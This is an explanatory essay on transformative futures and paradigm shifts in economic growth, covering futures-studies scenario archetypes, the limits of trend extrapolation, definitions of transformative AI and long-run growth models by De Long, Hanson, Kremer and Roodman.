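# Transformative futures: when a paradigm shift speeds up growth, and whether AI could be one

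## What is a transformative future?

A transformative future is one in which a system (an economy, an industry, a political order) gives way to a new system with new rules. It is usually contrasted with continued growth, also called the baseline, in which present trends go on without a major break. Both terms come from futures studies, a field that helps governments, companies and communities think about what may happen to them over the next few decades. Many forecasters use trend extrapolation, which means they fit a curve to past data and extend it, assuming that whatever produced the data will stay the same. That assumption fails in a transformative future, so the extended curve is no longer a reliable forecast.

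The industrial revolution is the standard historical example of a paradigm shift that speeds up growth, and AI is the current candidate. Some economists and many people at AI companies think AI could speed up growth as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Other economists expect AI to be a useful technology with modest effects. People on both sides use the word "transformative", often for very different amounts of change.

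### Possible, probable and preferable futures

Futurists commonly divide futures into three classes: possible, probable and preferable. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, finds the three in work from the 1970s onward. Norman Henchey included a fourth, the plausible, in 1978. In 1994 Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew the classes as a cone opening out from the present.

In Voros's version, a possible future might happen, perhaps through knowledge nobody has yet (his example is warp drive). A plausible future could happen given how people now think the world works. A probable future is likely to happen. People usually judge what is likely from current trends, often with numbers. A preferable future is one that somebody wants, so it can lie anywhere in the cone. Voros puts a single "projected" future at the centre. This baseline extends business as usual forward, and he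 says one could regard it as the most probable of the probable futures.

All of these are judgements that people make in the present, and they change. The Moon landing of 1969 went through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. The definition of "probable" can also mislead. A forecaster who judges probability from current trends will never call a future that breaks those trends probable, however good the reasons for expecting it.

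### Transformation as a type of future

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, devised the best-known scheme that treats transformation as a separate category of future. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), Dator recalls that he first hoped to find the one true future with good data and good models. He gave up because he kept finding forecasts that contradicted each other but made sense on their own premises. He began instead to collect images of the future from corporate plans, laws, politicians' speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and the closing chapters of books, and came to think that they all fell into four groups.

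- **Continued growth** is the official view of modern governments and organisations, which exist in large part to keep the economy growing.
- **Collapse** covers a fall to a lower stage of development, or extinction, from any cause: environmental, economic, moral, or something from outside such as an invasion or a meteor.
- **Discipline** is the future of people who think growth is undesirable or can't last, and who want society to organise itself around survival, fair distribution or some set of fundamental values.
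- **Transformation** is the future in which technology (Dator lists robotics and AI, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and space settlement) remakes all life, including human life, into something "posthuman".

Dator doesn't regard any of the four as a best or worst case, and he considers them equally likely in the long run. He also distinguishes his scheme from the common practice of giving one set of variables high, medium and low values. In his view, a ministry that publishes scenarios with growth of 1, 2 and 3 percent has presented the same image of the future three times. Inayatullah (2013), in *Futures studies theories and methods*, makes the same criticism of planners and economic forecasters, whose scenarios he finds are often mere deviations from each other.

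Edward Cornish, president of the World Future Society, worked with five scenarios, which Hyzy (2025), in *How Will AI Change the World by 2050?*, lists as surprise-free, optimistic, pessimistic, disastrous and transformative. Judging by their names, the first four sit on a single scale, from much worse than expected to better than expected, and the transformative scenario falls outside it. Cornish's list is a useful check on AI forecasts, because many of them include a central case, an upside and a downside but leave out the transformative scenario.

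Andy Hines and colleagues at the University of Houston adapted Dator's scheme for consulting work. *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons* (Hines, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as "the current way of doing things" and names four patterns it can follow. In baseline, the system carries on. In collapse, it gets stuck in dysfunction, which can be as ordinary as a recession. In new equilibrium, which replaces Dator's discipline, a shock forces the system to compromise to save its essentials; the paper's example is the bank bailouts of the Great Recession. In transformation, nobody can save the system, and a new one with new rules emerges.

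The Houston definition leaves out Dator's posthuman element. It defines a transformation as a change of rules, which values, politics or economics can drive as well as technology. This makes it more useful for questions about growth, because one can ask whether an economy's rules have changed without first deciding what will become of the human species. The definition leaves open what counts as "the rules", but its new-equilibrium category helps separate large changes from transformations. Suppose every firm adopts AI and half of all office jobs change beyond recognition, but the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year. If the question is about growth, this is a new equilibrium at most under the Houston scheme.

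### A test on 78 sets of old scenarios

Hines and colleagues also tried to find out how often transformations happen. They had noticed in their projects that "domains" (their word for the subject of a scenario project, such as credit unions or South African politics) seemed to pass through the archetypes in a regular order. The baseline holds for the next three to five years. The domain enters a zone of disruption roughly ten years out, when it goes into either collapse or new equilibrium, and transformation comes after that.

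To test the idea, the researchers needed old scenarios that they could compare with what had happened since. They found more than a hundred sets by searching the web, five futures journals, online archives, their own teaching files and projects that one of them had led. Team members matched each scenario to an archetype, graded the fit as high, medium or low, and threw out any set that contained a low fit. For each of the 78 remaining sets, an analyst then judged how far the domain had moved since the scenarios' starting date.

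| Where the domain had got to | All 78 sets | The 25 sets past their end date |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the baseline | 26 (33%) | 3 (12%) |
| Collapse | 22 (28%) | 7 (28%) |
| New equilibrium | 21 (27%) | 9 (36%) |
| Between collapse and new equilibrium | 2 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| Transformation | 7 (9%) | 5 (20%) |

Five of the seven transformations followed new equilibrium. One followed something between new equilibrium and collapse, and one (demand for broadband) came straight from the baseline. None followed a plain collapse, which goes against the popular belief that big changes need a crisis, but Hines and colleagues say the sample is too small to settle this.

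The percentages are weaker evidence than the table might suggest. Only 25 sets had finished, so the 9 percent figure mostly reflects domains that still had time left. The 20 percent figure is based on five cases, and an author of the study had helped write the scenarios for four of them. The analysts belonged to the team that had proposed the pattern, and they used their own judgement, with no fixed criterion, to decide when a domain had moved from one archetype to the next. They admit that they may have missed transformations that took a different form from the one in the scenario. The finished sets also cover only ten to sixteen years each, and the authors say that transformations tend to take decades. Finally, a domain is much smaller than a whole economy, so we can infer little about how often world growth changes its rules from how often the chemical industry or the hotel trade does.

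Hines and colleagues conclude more broadly that the journey to transformation is "rarely rapid", and they base this on history as much as on the 78 sets. Kerosene, gas and arc lamps competed for decades to replace the candle before the cheap incandescent bulb won out in the twentieth century. Cities in the West began to replace horses in the late nineteenth century, but cars did not fully dominate the American landscape until the 1950s.

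How slow a transformation looks depends on when one starts counting. Hines and colleagues count from the first weak signals of change, which they concede makes every transformation look longer. Airbnb took twelve years from its founding to its stock-market flotation, but they suggest one could call it a thirty-year journey by counting from the couch-surfing of the late 1990s, and both descriptions are fair. Because their count includes the early build-up, a transformation can be slow overall and still end in a sharp change in the growth rate. "Rarely rapid" is therefore weaker evidence against a sudden acceleration than it sounds.

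Hines and colleagues also claim that people living through a transformation see false starts and competing paths, and may only recognise afterwards that the system has changed.

Popular histories of how Edison made the candle obsolete and Ford did the same to the horse leave out the confusion at the time. If that is right, neither the lack of an obvious break nor excitement in a technology's early years is good evidence of whether a transformation is under way.

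### What a paradigm is

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" for the framework that a scientific community shares, which includes the theories its members take for granted, the methods they trust, and the model solutions that teach students what good problems and answers look like. Most scientists spend their careers solving puzzles within such a framework, work that Kuhn called normal science. When results don't fit, scientists usually explain them eventually or ignore them. But sometimes these results accumulate until the field loses confidence in its framework and a rival replaces it, as Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy replaced Ptolemy's. Because the new framework changes which questions are worth asking, Kuhn doubted that scientists could compare it with the old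 one on a fully neutral scale.

Economists of technology borrowed the idea in the 1980s. Giovanni Dosi argued in 1982 that engineers also share a framework, which guides which problems they work on and which principles and materials they use. Progress within that framework follows a fairly predictable path, such as the steady improvement of the piston engine. A new technological paradigm, such as the jet engine, starts a new path. Carlota Perez extended the idea to whole economies and called it a "techno-economic paradigm".

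The idea of a paradigm shift can be extended further, to the way an economy grows. The economic historian Joel Mokyr applies it to the industrial revolution, which he calls "a phase transition in economic history, in which the old parameters no longer hold" (quoted in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*). A paradigm shift in this sense replaces the technologies and institutions that determine how an economy grows. It should appear in the data as a structural break, a date after which the relation that generated a series no longer holds.

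The analogy with Kuhn is loose in one helpful way. Economists do have a common scale, output, for comparing the years before and after a shift, though it works badly for goods that didn't exist before. So they can check against numbers whether a paradigm has shifted. It also means that Dosi's kind of shift can happen without Mokyr's, because engineers may change nearly everything about how they solve problems while the economy grows at the same rate as before.

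### The arithmetic of growth

Rich economies already have exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage per period. An economy that grows at a steady 2 percent a year is about seven times as large after a century. People often say that AI will bring "exponential growth", but the claim worth testing is that growth will move to a higher rate, or that the rate itself will keep rising.

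A constant growth rate implies a constant doubling time. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives doubling times for four growth rates and shows how much richer people would be after 15 years. The last column assumes a constant population and a starting average income of $50,000, in constant prices.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years (start = 1) | An income of $50,000 becomes |
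|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 | $67,000 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2.0 | $100,000 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 | $407,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | $2.6 million |

The 15-year question is useful because percentages are hard to picture. Annual growth of 15 percent and 30 percent both sound very fast, but after 15 years the economy growing at 30 percent would be more than six times the size of the other. Someone who forecasts 30 percent has to be ready to say what people would make and buy with 51 times today's output, and what would supply the energy and materials. Asking the question also helps show whether they only mean that growth might reach 30 percent for a year or two.

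Even a forecast that sounds cautious can imply a large change. At 4.7 percent growth a year, far below 30 percent, output doubles in 15 years, leaving people about 48 percent richer than they would be with 2 percent growth. Anyone who expects AI to make the world ten times richer in 15 years is in effect forecasting growth of about 16.6 percent a year.

People also confuse the level of output with its rate of growth. Suppose a new technology makes every worker 20 percent more productive, and firms take 15 years to adopt it. Growth rises from 2 percent to about 3.2 percent during adoption, then returns to 2 percent. The economy stays 20 percent larger than it would have been, but it doubles no faster than before. According to *Understanding AI and productivity*, published in 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, a lasting increase in annual productivity growth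 from 1.5 to 2.2 percent would leave GDP per head 7 percent higher after a decade. EIG calls that substantial but hardly unprecedented.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so doubling times shrink. For example, an economy might double in 35 years, then in 17.5, then in 8.75, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. An infinite series of such doublings would take only 70 years, so on paper output becomes infinite within a lifetime. Something has to stop this process in a real economy, but people disagree about how far it could go first. The 15-year question is a poor guide to this kind of growth, since for its first 35 years the economy in the example looks exactly like one on the 2 percent path.

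In this literature, "explosive growth" usually means growth in world output of about 30 percent a year or more. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) cites this threshold from a report by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, and puts it at roughly ten times the average growth rate of the industrial age.

### When would AI count as transformative?

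Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave the term "transformative AI" its best-known definition in 2016. It covers any future AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the AI's effects, not on whether the AI thinks like a person or whether it is one system or thousands of narrow ones.

The word "comparable" is ambiguous. An AI transition might match the industrial revolution in the total amount of change or in how much the growth rate changed, without matching it in both. The industrial revolution took Britain about a century, from the middle of the eighteenth to the middle of the nineteenth. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal take Karnofsky to mean a change as large as the industrial revolution in a much shorter time, which is more than the wording requires.

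Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that people use "transformative" for changes of quite different sizes, so they propose three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. At the first level, the change stays within one important part of life. Nuclear weapons, for example, permanently altered war and diplomacy, but few people would call them a general-purpose technology, which is a technology that spreads across most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, at the second level, is a general-purpose technology and had much wider effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the agricultural and industrial revolutions at the third level, and they argue that electricity alone did not change the nature of civilisation, or the measures of human well-being,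 as much as those revolutions did.

Other definitions set a threshold for the share of work that AI does. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey, uses AI that replaces humans in at least 50 percent of economically useful work. The investor Vinod Khosla has suggested 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. One weakness of this approach, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, is that the tasks people do change over time. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of what people did for a living in 1800, and people found other work. An economy can therefore pass such a threshold without explosive growth.

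Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later defined transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technical progress. If the historical average is 1 percent a year, which is about right for the United States, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. After 15 years at that rate, the same labour and capital would produce 56 to 108 percent more, compared with 16 percent more at the old rate. Extra investment would increase output further. This would be a large change by any past standard, but it is still much closer to the 4.7 percent row of the growth table than to the 30 percent row.

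The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, have also described transformative AI by what it can do. Their introduction to a 2025 conference volume on the subject borrows the phrase a "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They asked contributors to assume that such a technology exists and to work out what follows. That is a sensible premise for a conference, but as a definition it would not settle whether the technology makes the economy grow faster.

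| Definition | What one would measure | The least that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Historical significance | A transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, lowest level | Irreversibility | Permanent change in one important domain, such as war |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | Share of work | AI replaces humans in half of economically useful work |
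| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, as Wladawsky-Berger reports it | TFP growth | Three times the historical average |
| Explosive growth | Growth of world output | About 30 percent a year |

An AI that doubled world output in 15 years, after which growth returned to its old rate, would come close to the lower edge of the productivity definition. Growth during those years would be about a sixth of the rate required for explosive growth. Whether the AI met Karnofsky's standard would depend on how one reads "comparable". An AI that gave governments a permanent and unbreakable system of surveillance while output grew at 2 percent would count as transformative under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, at least at their lowest level, but it would not meet either of the growth measures.

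## Why does extending a trend miss a change of paradigm?

Data from before a paradigm change describe the old system, so even a curve that fits them well can only be used to forecast how that system would continue. Forecasters know this but still extend trends because the method usually works better than the alternatives.

### The steps of an extrapolation

The growth economist Charles Jones (1995) imagines an economist in 1929 who has records of American GDP per head back to 1880 and wants to forecast its level in 1987.

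She first chooses a series, GDP per head, and then a curve to fit to it. Jones has her use a straight line through the natural logarithm of GDP per head. Constant percentage growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so by choosing it she already assumes exponential growth. She fits the line by finding the slope and height that make the total of the squared gaps between line and data as small as possible, then extends it to 1987 and reads off the answer. She also has to assume that whatever made the economy grow between 1880 and 1929 will go on working in the same way for another 58 years.

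The line's good fit to the years 1880 to 1929 does not support that last assumption, because other curves may fit those years about as well and then diverge from it.

In this case the assumption held, even though the Depression, a world war and the arrival of the computer all came during the forecast period. The forecast would have missed by only about 5 percent of GDP, an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the annual growth rate over 58 years.

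### The surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, turned this kind of default into a method. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) combined long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, such as urbanisation and economic growth, into a "surprise-free" projection, which they defined as the one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. They meant it as a baseline for comparison and disagreement, and did not expect it to come true in full. They said it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without many surprises.

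A surprise-free projection allows more judgement than simple curve-fitting does. For world population in 2000, Kahn and Wiener put the "naive" extension of current tendencies at 7.2 billion and their own figure at 6.4 billion. The actual number was just under 6.2 billion. They did worse on output. The American economy produced $692 billion in 1965, and their best estimate for 2000 was close to the top of a range that ended near $4,000 billion. Reaching the top would have taken growth of about 5 percent a year, but the economy grew at a little over 3 percent. They also excluded 10 percent annual growth in China as a surprise, and China went on to grow at about that rate for some three decades.

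Even so, it is sensible to assume by default that a trend will continue, because plausible reasons for trends to end are much more common than real breaks. In 1933, for example, it was plausible that American growth had ended, since GDP per head had fallen by nearly 20 percent in four years. But according to Jones's survey *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the economy was already passing its previous peak by 1939.

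The American record makes extending a trend look somewhat more reliable than it is. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, says that a constant trend is only an approximation, because growth per head averaged 2.20 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74 percent after 1970. Growth in the United States has also been unusually steady. A trend line fitted in 1929 to incomes in Taiwan or South Korea would have been badly wrong by 1987.

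### 1700: missing an acceleration

Suppose someone in 1700 had forecast world output by extending the trend of the previous two centuries. Estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison imply that output grew by about 0.2 percent a year over that period. At that rate, output in 2000 would have been 1.8 times its level in 1700, but on Maddison's figures it was about a hundred times as large.

The forecaster would have been just as wrong about income per head. Kahn and Wiener cite the view that, until the last two or three centuries, no large society had produced more than about $200 per person a year, in 1960s dollars. By 1965 the United States was producing about $3,560. Fitting the trend more carefully would not have helped, because in 1700 the first practical steam engine was still twelve years away and the factories that later drove growth contributed nothing to output.

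With a much longer series and a curve that let the growth rate rise, our forecaster could have expected some acceleration, though not its date or cause. Jones and Romer (2010) list as a basic fact that growth in both population and GDP per person sped up over thousands of years, from virtually zero. This does not by itself show that forecasts over the very long run should use an accelerating curve.

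### 1960: missing a slowdown

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published such a curve for world population in the journal *Science*. In most species, crowding slows growth. The three argued that people are different, because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, *N*:

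growth rate = *a* × *N*^(1/*k*)

The constants *a* and *k* had to come from the data, which were 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of *k* was 0.99. With *k* so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, so twice as many people grow twice as fast in percentage terms. Solving the equation gives the population in year *t*:

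*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

At *t* = 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the denominator is zero and the formula gives an infinite population. The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was partly for effect. The 1960 curve grows faster than an exponential curve, which never reaches infinity on any date. Some press coverage of the anniversary, including UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), wrongly calls the model exponential.

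The curve fitted very well, with a typical error of about 7 percent across two thousand years. Von Foerster and his colleagues worked out that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They concluded that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

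The table compares their formula, evaluated at the middle of each year, with United Nations estimates and projections.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | UN figure (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The last figure is the UN projection for 1 July 2026, which StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives as 8.30 billion, growing at 0.83 percent a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month.

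Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because food ran out or there was a catastrophe. As child mortality fell, schooling spread and contraception became reliable, parents chose smaller families, and the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The model assumed that better technology would always mean faster population growth, which had been roughly true for most of history but stopped being true once people became rich enough.

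The growth rate of world population peaked in 1963 at just over 2 percent (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The formula gave only about 1.55 percent for that year, so the real population was pulling ahead of the curve even as its growth rate began to fall. In 1987, Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The total did not fall behind the curve until around 1993 or 1994. For three decades, anyone who checked the forecast against total population would have found it doing well, although the process behind population growth had already changed.

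The stated margin of error showed how precisely the data fixed the date if the curve was right, but didn't include the chance that the curve was wrong. A short article called *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a doomsday around 2100, with *k* at 1.17, also fits the data reasonably well.

Assuming a constant growth rate would have been wrong in 1700, and assuming a rising one was wrong in 1960. In both cases, the data available at the time could not have shown which assumption was right.

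### How statisticians find a break

A structural break is easier to find afterwards. The standard test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, starts with a suspected date. The statistician fits one line to the whole series and adds up the squared errors, *S*. She then fits separate lines to the years before and after the date, with squared errors *S*₁ and *S*₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so she has to ask whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

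*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / *p*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂) / (*n* − 2*p*)]

Here *n* is the number of observations and *p* is the number of constants in each line (two, for slope and height). A large *F* is evidence of a break.

If nobody knows the date of the break in advance, the statistician can test every candidate date and keep the largest *F*. She then needs a stricter threshold, because a search over many dates will turn up some large values by luck. She also has to exclude dates near either end of the series, commonly the first and last 15 percent, because a line through three or four points could have almost any slope. With annual data starting in 1950, she could not test for a break in 2023 until about 2036. Other methods monitor new data as they arrive and can detect a break sooner, but they raise more false alarms and still need data from after the break.

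The smaller a change in growth, the more years of data it takes to detect. Suppose growth in a rich country typically strays about 2 percentage points from its average in any one year. The average over *n* years is then uncertain by about 2/√*n* points. If a change must be twice that uncertainty to count as detected, a rise from 2 to 3 percent takes 16 years to detect. A fall as small as the one Jones reports after 1970, from 2.20 to 1.74 percent, would take about 75 years by this rough rule, though economists noticed it sooner, partly by looking at productivity. A jump to 10 percent would stand out within a year or two, but it would take longer to know whether it would last.

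### AI and the choice of trend

The choice of which trend to extend is unusually important for AI. Extending GDP in rich countries gives growth of about 2 percent a year. Extending the capability of AI systems, which has been rising fast, leads before long to systems that can do most of the work people now do at a computer, including research. Many people who extend this second trend conclude that GDP must depart from its past trend. Since both sides are extrapolating, each can claim that its own forecast is the surprise-free one.

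The trends in AI capability and GDP conflict only if AI capability has a strong effect on output. Otherwise both can continue, just as the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for half a century while GDP per head in rich countries kept growing at about 2 percent a year. People who extend the GDP trend are therefore assuming either that AI progress will slow down or that it will affect output as weakly as better chips did, while people who forecast a break are assuming that the effect will be strong. Fitting either curve more carefully will not settle the dispute, because neither curve shows how strongly AI capability affects output.

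It would help to have a mechanism, an account of how capability turns into output that people can check step by step. The blogger Scott Alexander takes one from the 1960 paper. In his reading, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed and broke the loop. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers. For that to work, AI has to do research that would otherwise need people, the research has to raise output, and people have to spend enough of the extra output on more AI. The 1960 forecast is also a warning, because its mechanism was plausible but one step stopped holding.

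Earlier cases are also evidence, though there are few and people disagree about which resemble AI. One small example is a list Kahn and Wiener made in 1967 of a hundred innovations they thought almost certain by 2000, including pervasive business use of computers and, perhaps, two-way pocket phones. Those two arrived, but American growth was still well below Kahn and Wiener's best estimate. This only weakly supports people who forecast by extending the GDP trend, because the list also included months-long human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons, which did not arrive.

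The population case suggests watching for early signs in rates of change, and in what drives them, before totals, because births per woman gave better warning than the number of people alive. A sign is useful only if the two sides expect different things. Both expect more firms to adopt AI, so wider adoption is little evidence for either. Productivity growth well above its past range, in industries that use AI and not just in those that build it, would be evidence that capability drives output. If AI systems could do most office work and productivity growth still hadn't changed years later, that would be evidence for those who extend the GDP trend.

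## Has economic growth changed speed before?

World output now doubles about every twenty years. In the farming era a doubling took roughly a thousand years, and before farming it took far longer. Researchers agree that growth has sped up, but they disagree about whether this happened in a few separate jumps or in one long acceleration. They also disagree about how much we can learn from either pattern about the next hundred years.

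### The record and where it comes from

Much of the work on this question uses figures compiled by the Berkeley economist Brad De Long in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). The table shows growth rates calculated from one of his series for world output.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 0.0004% | about 200,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
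| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 900 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.37% | 190 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 1.2% | 60 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.9% | 36 years |
| 1950 to 1990 | 4.2% | 17 years |

Output doubled again between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy.

For each date, De Long multiplied an estimate of population by an estimate of income per head. He took the populations from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by the economist Michael Kremer, who took most of the early ones from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The atlas relies largely on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for dates after 200 BC, and on archaeology and anthropology for earlier dates. McEvedy and Jones wrote, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

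The income figures are less reliable. Angus Maddison's estimates go back only to 1820. De Long noticed that between then and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. He assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. Those estimates therefore add no separate evidence about how well people lived.

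He also had to decide how to count goods that nobody could buy in 1800. He estimates that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on such goods, so in his preferred series he multiplied growth since 1800 by four, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Output rose 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 in that series, compared with 59-fold in the unadjusted series used in the table.

Most published estimates of early population are close together, but De Long warns that this agreement doesn't show they are correct. Even quite small errors could change whether growth appears to speed up. His figures put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years from then until 1500. If the true figure for AD 1 were 255 million, 50% higher, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and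 2,030 years, and growth would have slowed down instead. We don't really know, then, whether growth accelerated between the start of farming and 1500. The rise since 1500, especially since 1800, is much too large for this kind of error to explain.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Robin Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) treats history as a series of growth modes, which are long periods of exponential growth, each with its own typical rate. A new, faster mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy and keeps growing at its own rate until it is the larger part and determines the growth rate of the whole. Early farmers, for example, seem to have multiplied for several thousand years before they made much difference to world population.

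To combine an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*, Hanson uses this formula:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The number *a* controls how sudden the change is. If *a* is 1, the two modes add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero spreads it over a long time. Hanson's best fit gives 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It gives 0.094 for industry, a very gradual change, which he attributes to farming and industry helping each other.

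| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 |

Hanson estimates the speed of a possible next mode by assuming that the next speed-up will be drawn from the same distribution as the past ones. He divides 6.3 years by each of the three past ratios and gets doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000), he gives the doubling time as "days" and adds that the evidence suggests this only weakly. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. Hanson admits that it is hard to see how this could happen, and he expects growth on anything like this scale to reach physical limits within a few decades.

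Three similar ratios are weak evidence, and only two of them compare economies. The first compares growth in the hunting era with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Without it, only two ratios remain, and two numbers can easily be similar by chance.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fits nearly as well (an average error of 1.8 percent, against 1.7). The extra mode makes the past speed-ups much less alike, and the same method then gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years. A four-year doubling time would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling every two weeks.

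The date of the next transition is even harder to predict. Hanson's estimates include 1976, 1996, 2072 and 2120, depending on what he assumes the modes have in common, and the first two had already passed when he wrote. He tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would rise 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it rose 37-fold. That is impressive, but industry was already well established by 1900, so the test is only weak evidence about whether anyone can predict a mode that hasn't started.

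The fitted model did less well in a later test. In the model, the world is still moving towards the 6.3-year doubling time, and growth should have reached between 5 and 6 percent a year by 2020. Output grew by only about 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. Adding the roughly 0.7 points a year that Hanson's series allows for new goods doesn't close the gap.

In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson still expects a mode in which the economy doubles every month or faster, though he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". I think he is more persuasive when he makes the simpler point that a correct forecast would have sounded just as absurd before each of the earlier transitions.

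### More people, more ideas

Kremer treats growth as one continuous process rather than dividing it into separate modes as Hanson does. Kremer's model starts with an equation for output, *Y* = *A* × *p*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and α is less than 1. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before.

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. People multiply whenever income is above subsistence, until their numbers bring it back down. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income:

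growth of *p* = growth of *A* / (1 − α)

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so twice as many people means technology improves twice as fast. With *g* for inventiveness per person, the growth of *A* is *g* × *p*. Putting the two together gives:

growth of *p* = [*g* / (1 − α)] × *p*

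Kremer tested whether the growth rate is proportional to population, as in the 1960 forecast, using 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight. When he tested for a break at the industrial revolution, he found none in 1800 using the full series, but could find one if he ended the data at 1960.

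Kremer also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from each other for roughly ten thousand years. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 the regions ranked in technology in the same order as in land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people lacked even the boomerang. Kremer puts the odds of that order arising by chance at 1 in 24. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

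Roodman applies the same idea to output, which he considers a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate. His basic equation is:

growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*^*B*

Here *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential when *B* is zero and faster than exponential when *B* is above zero, in which case the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using data from 10,000 BC to 2019. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

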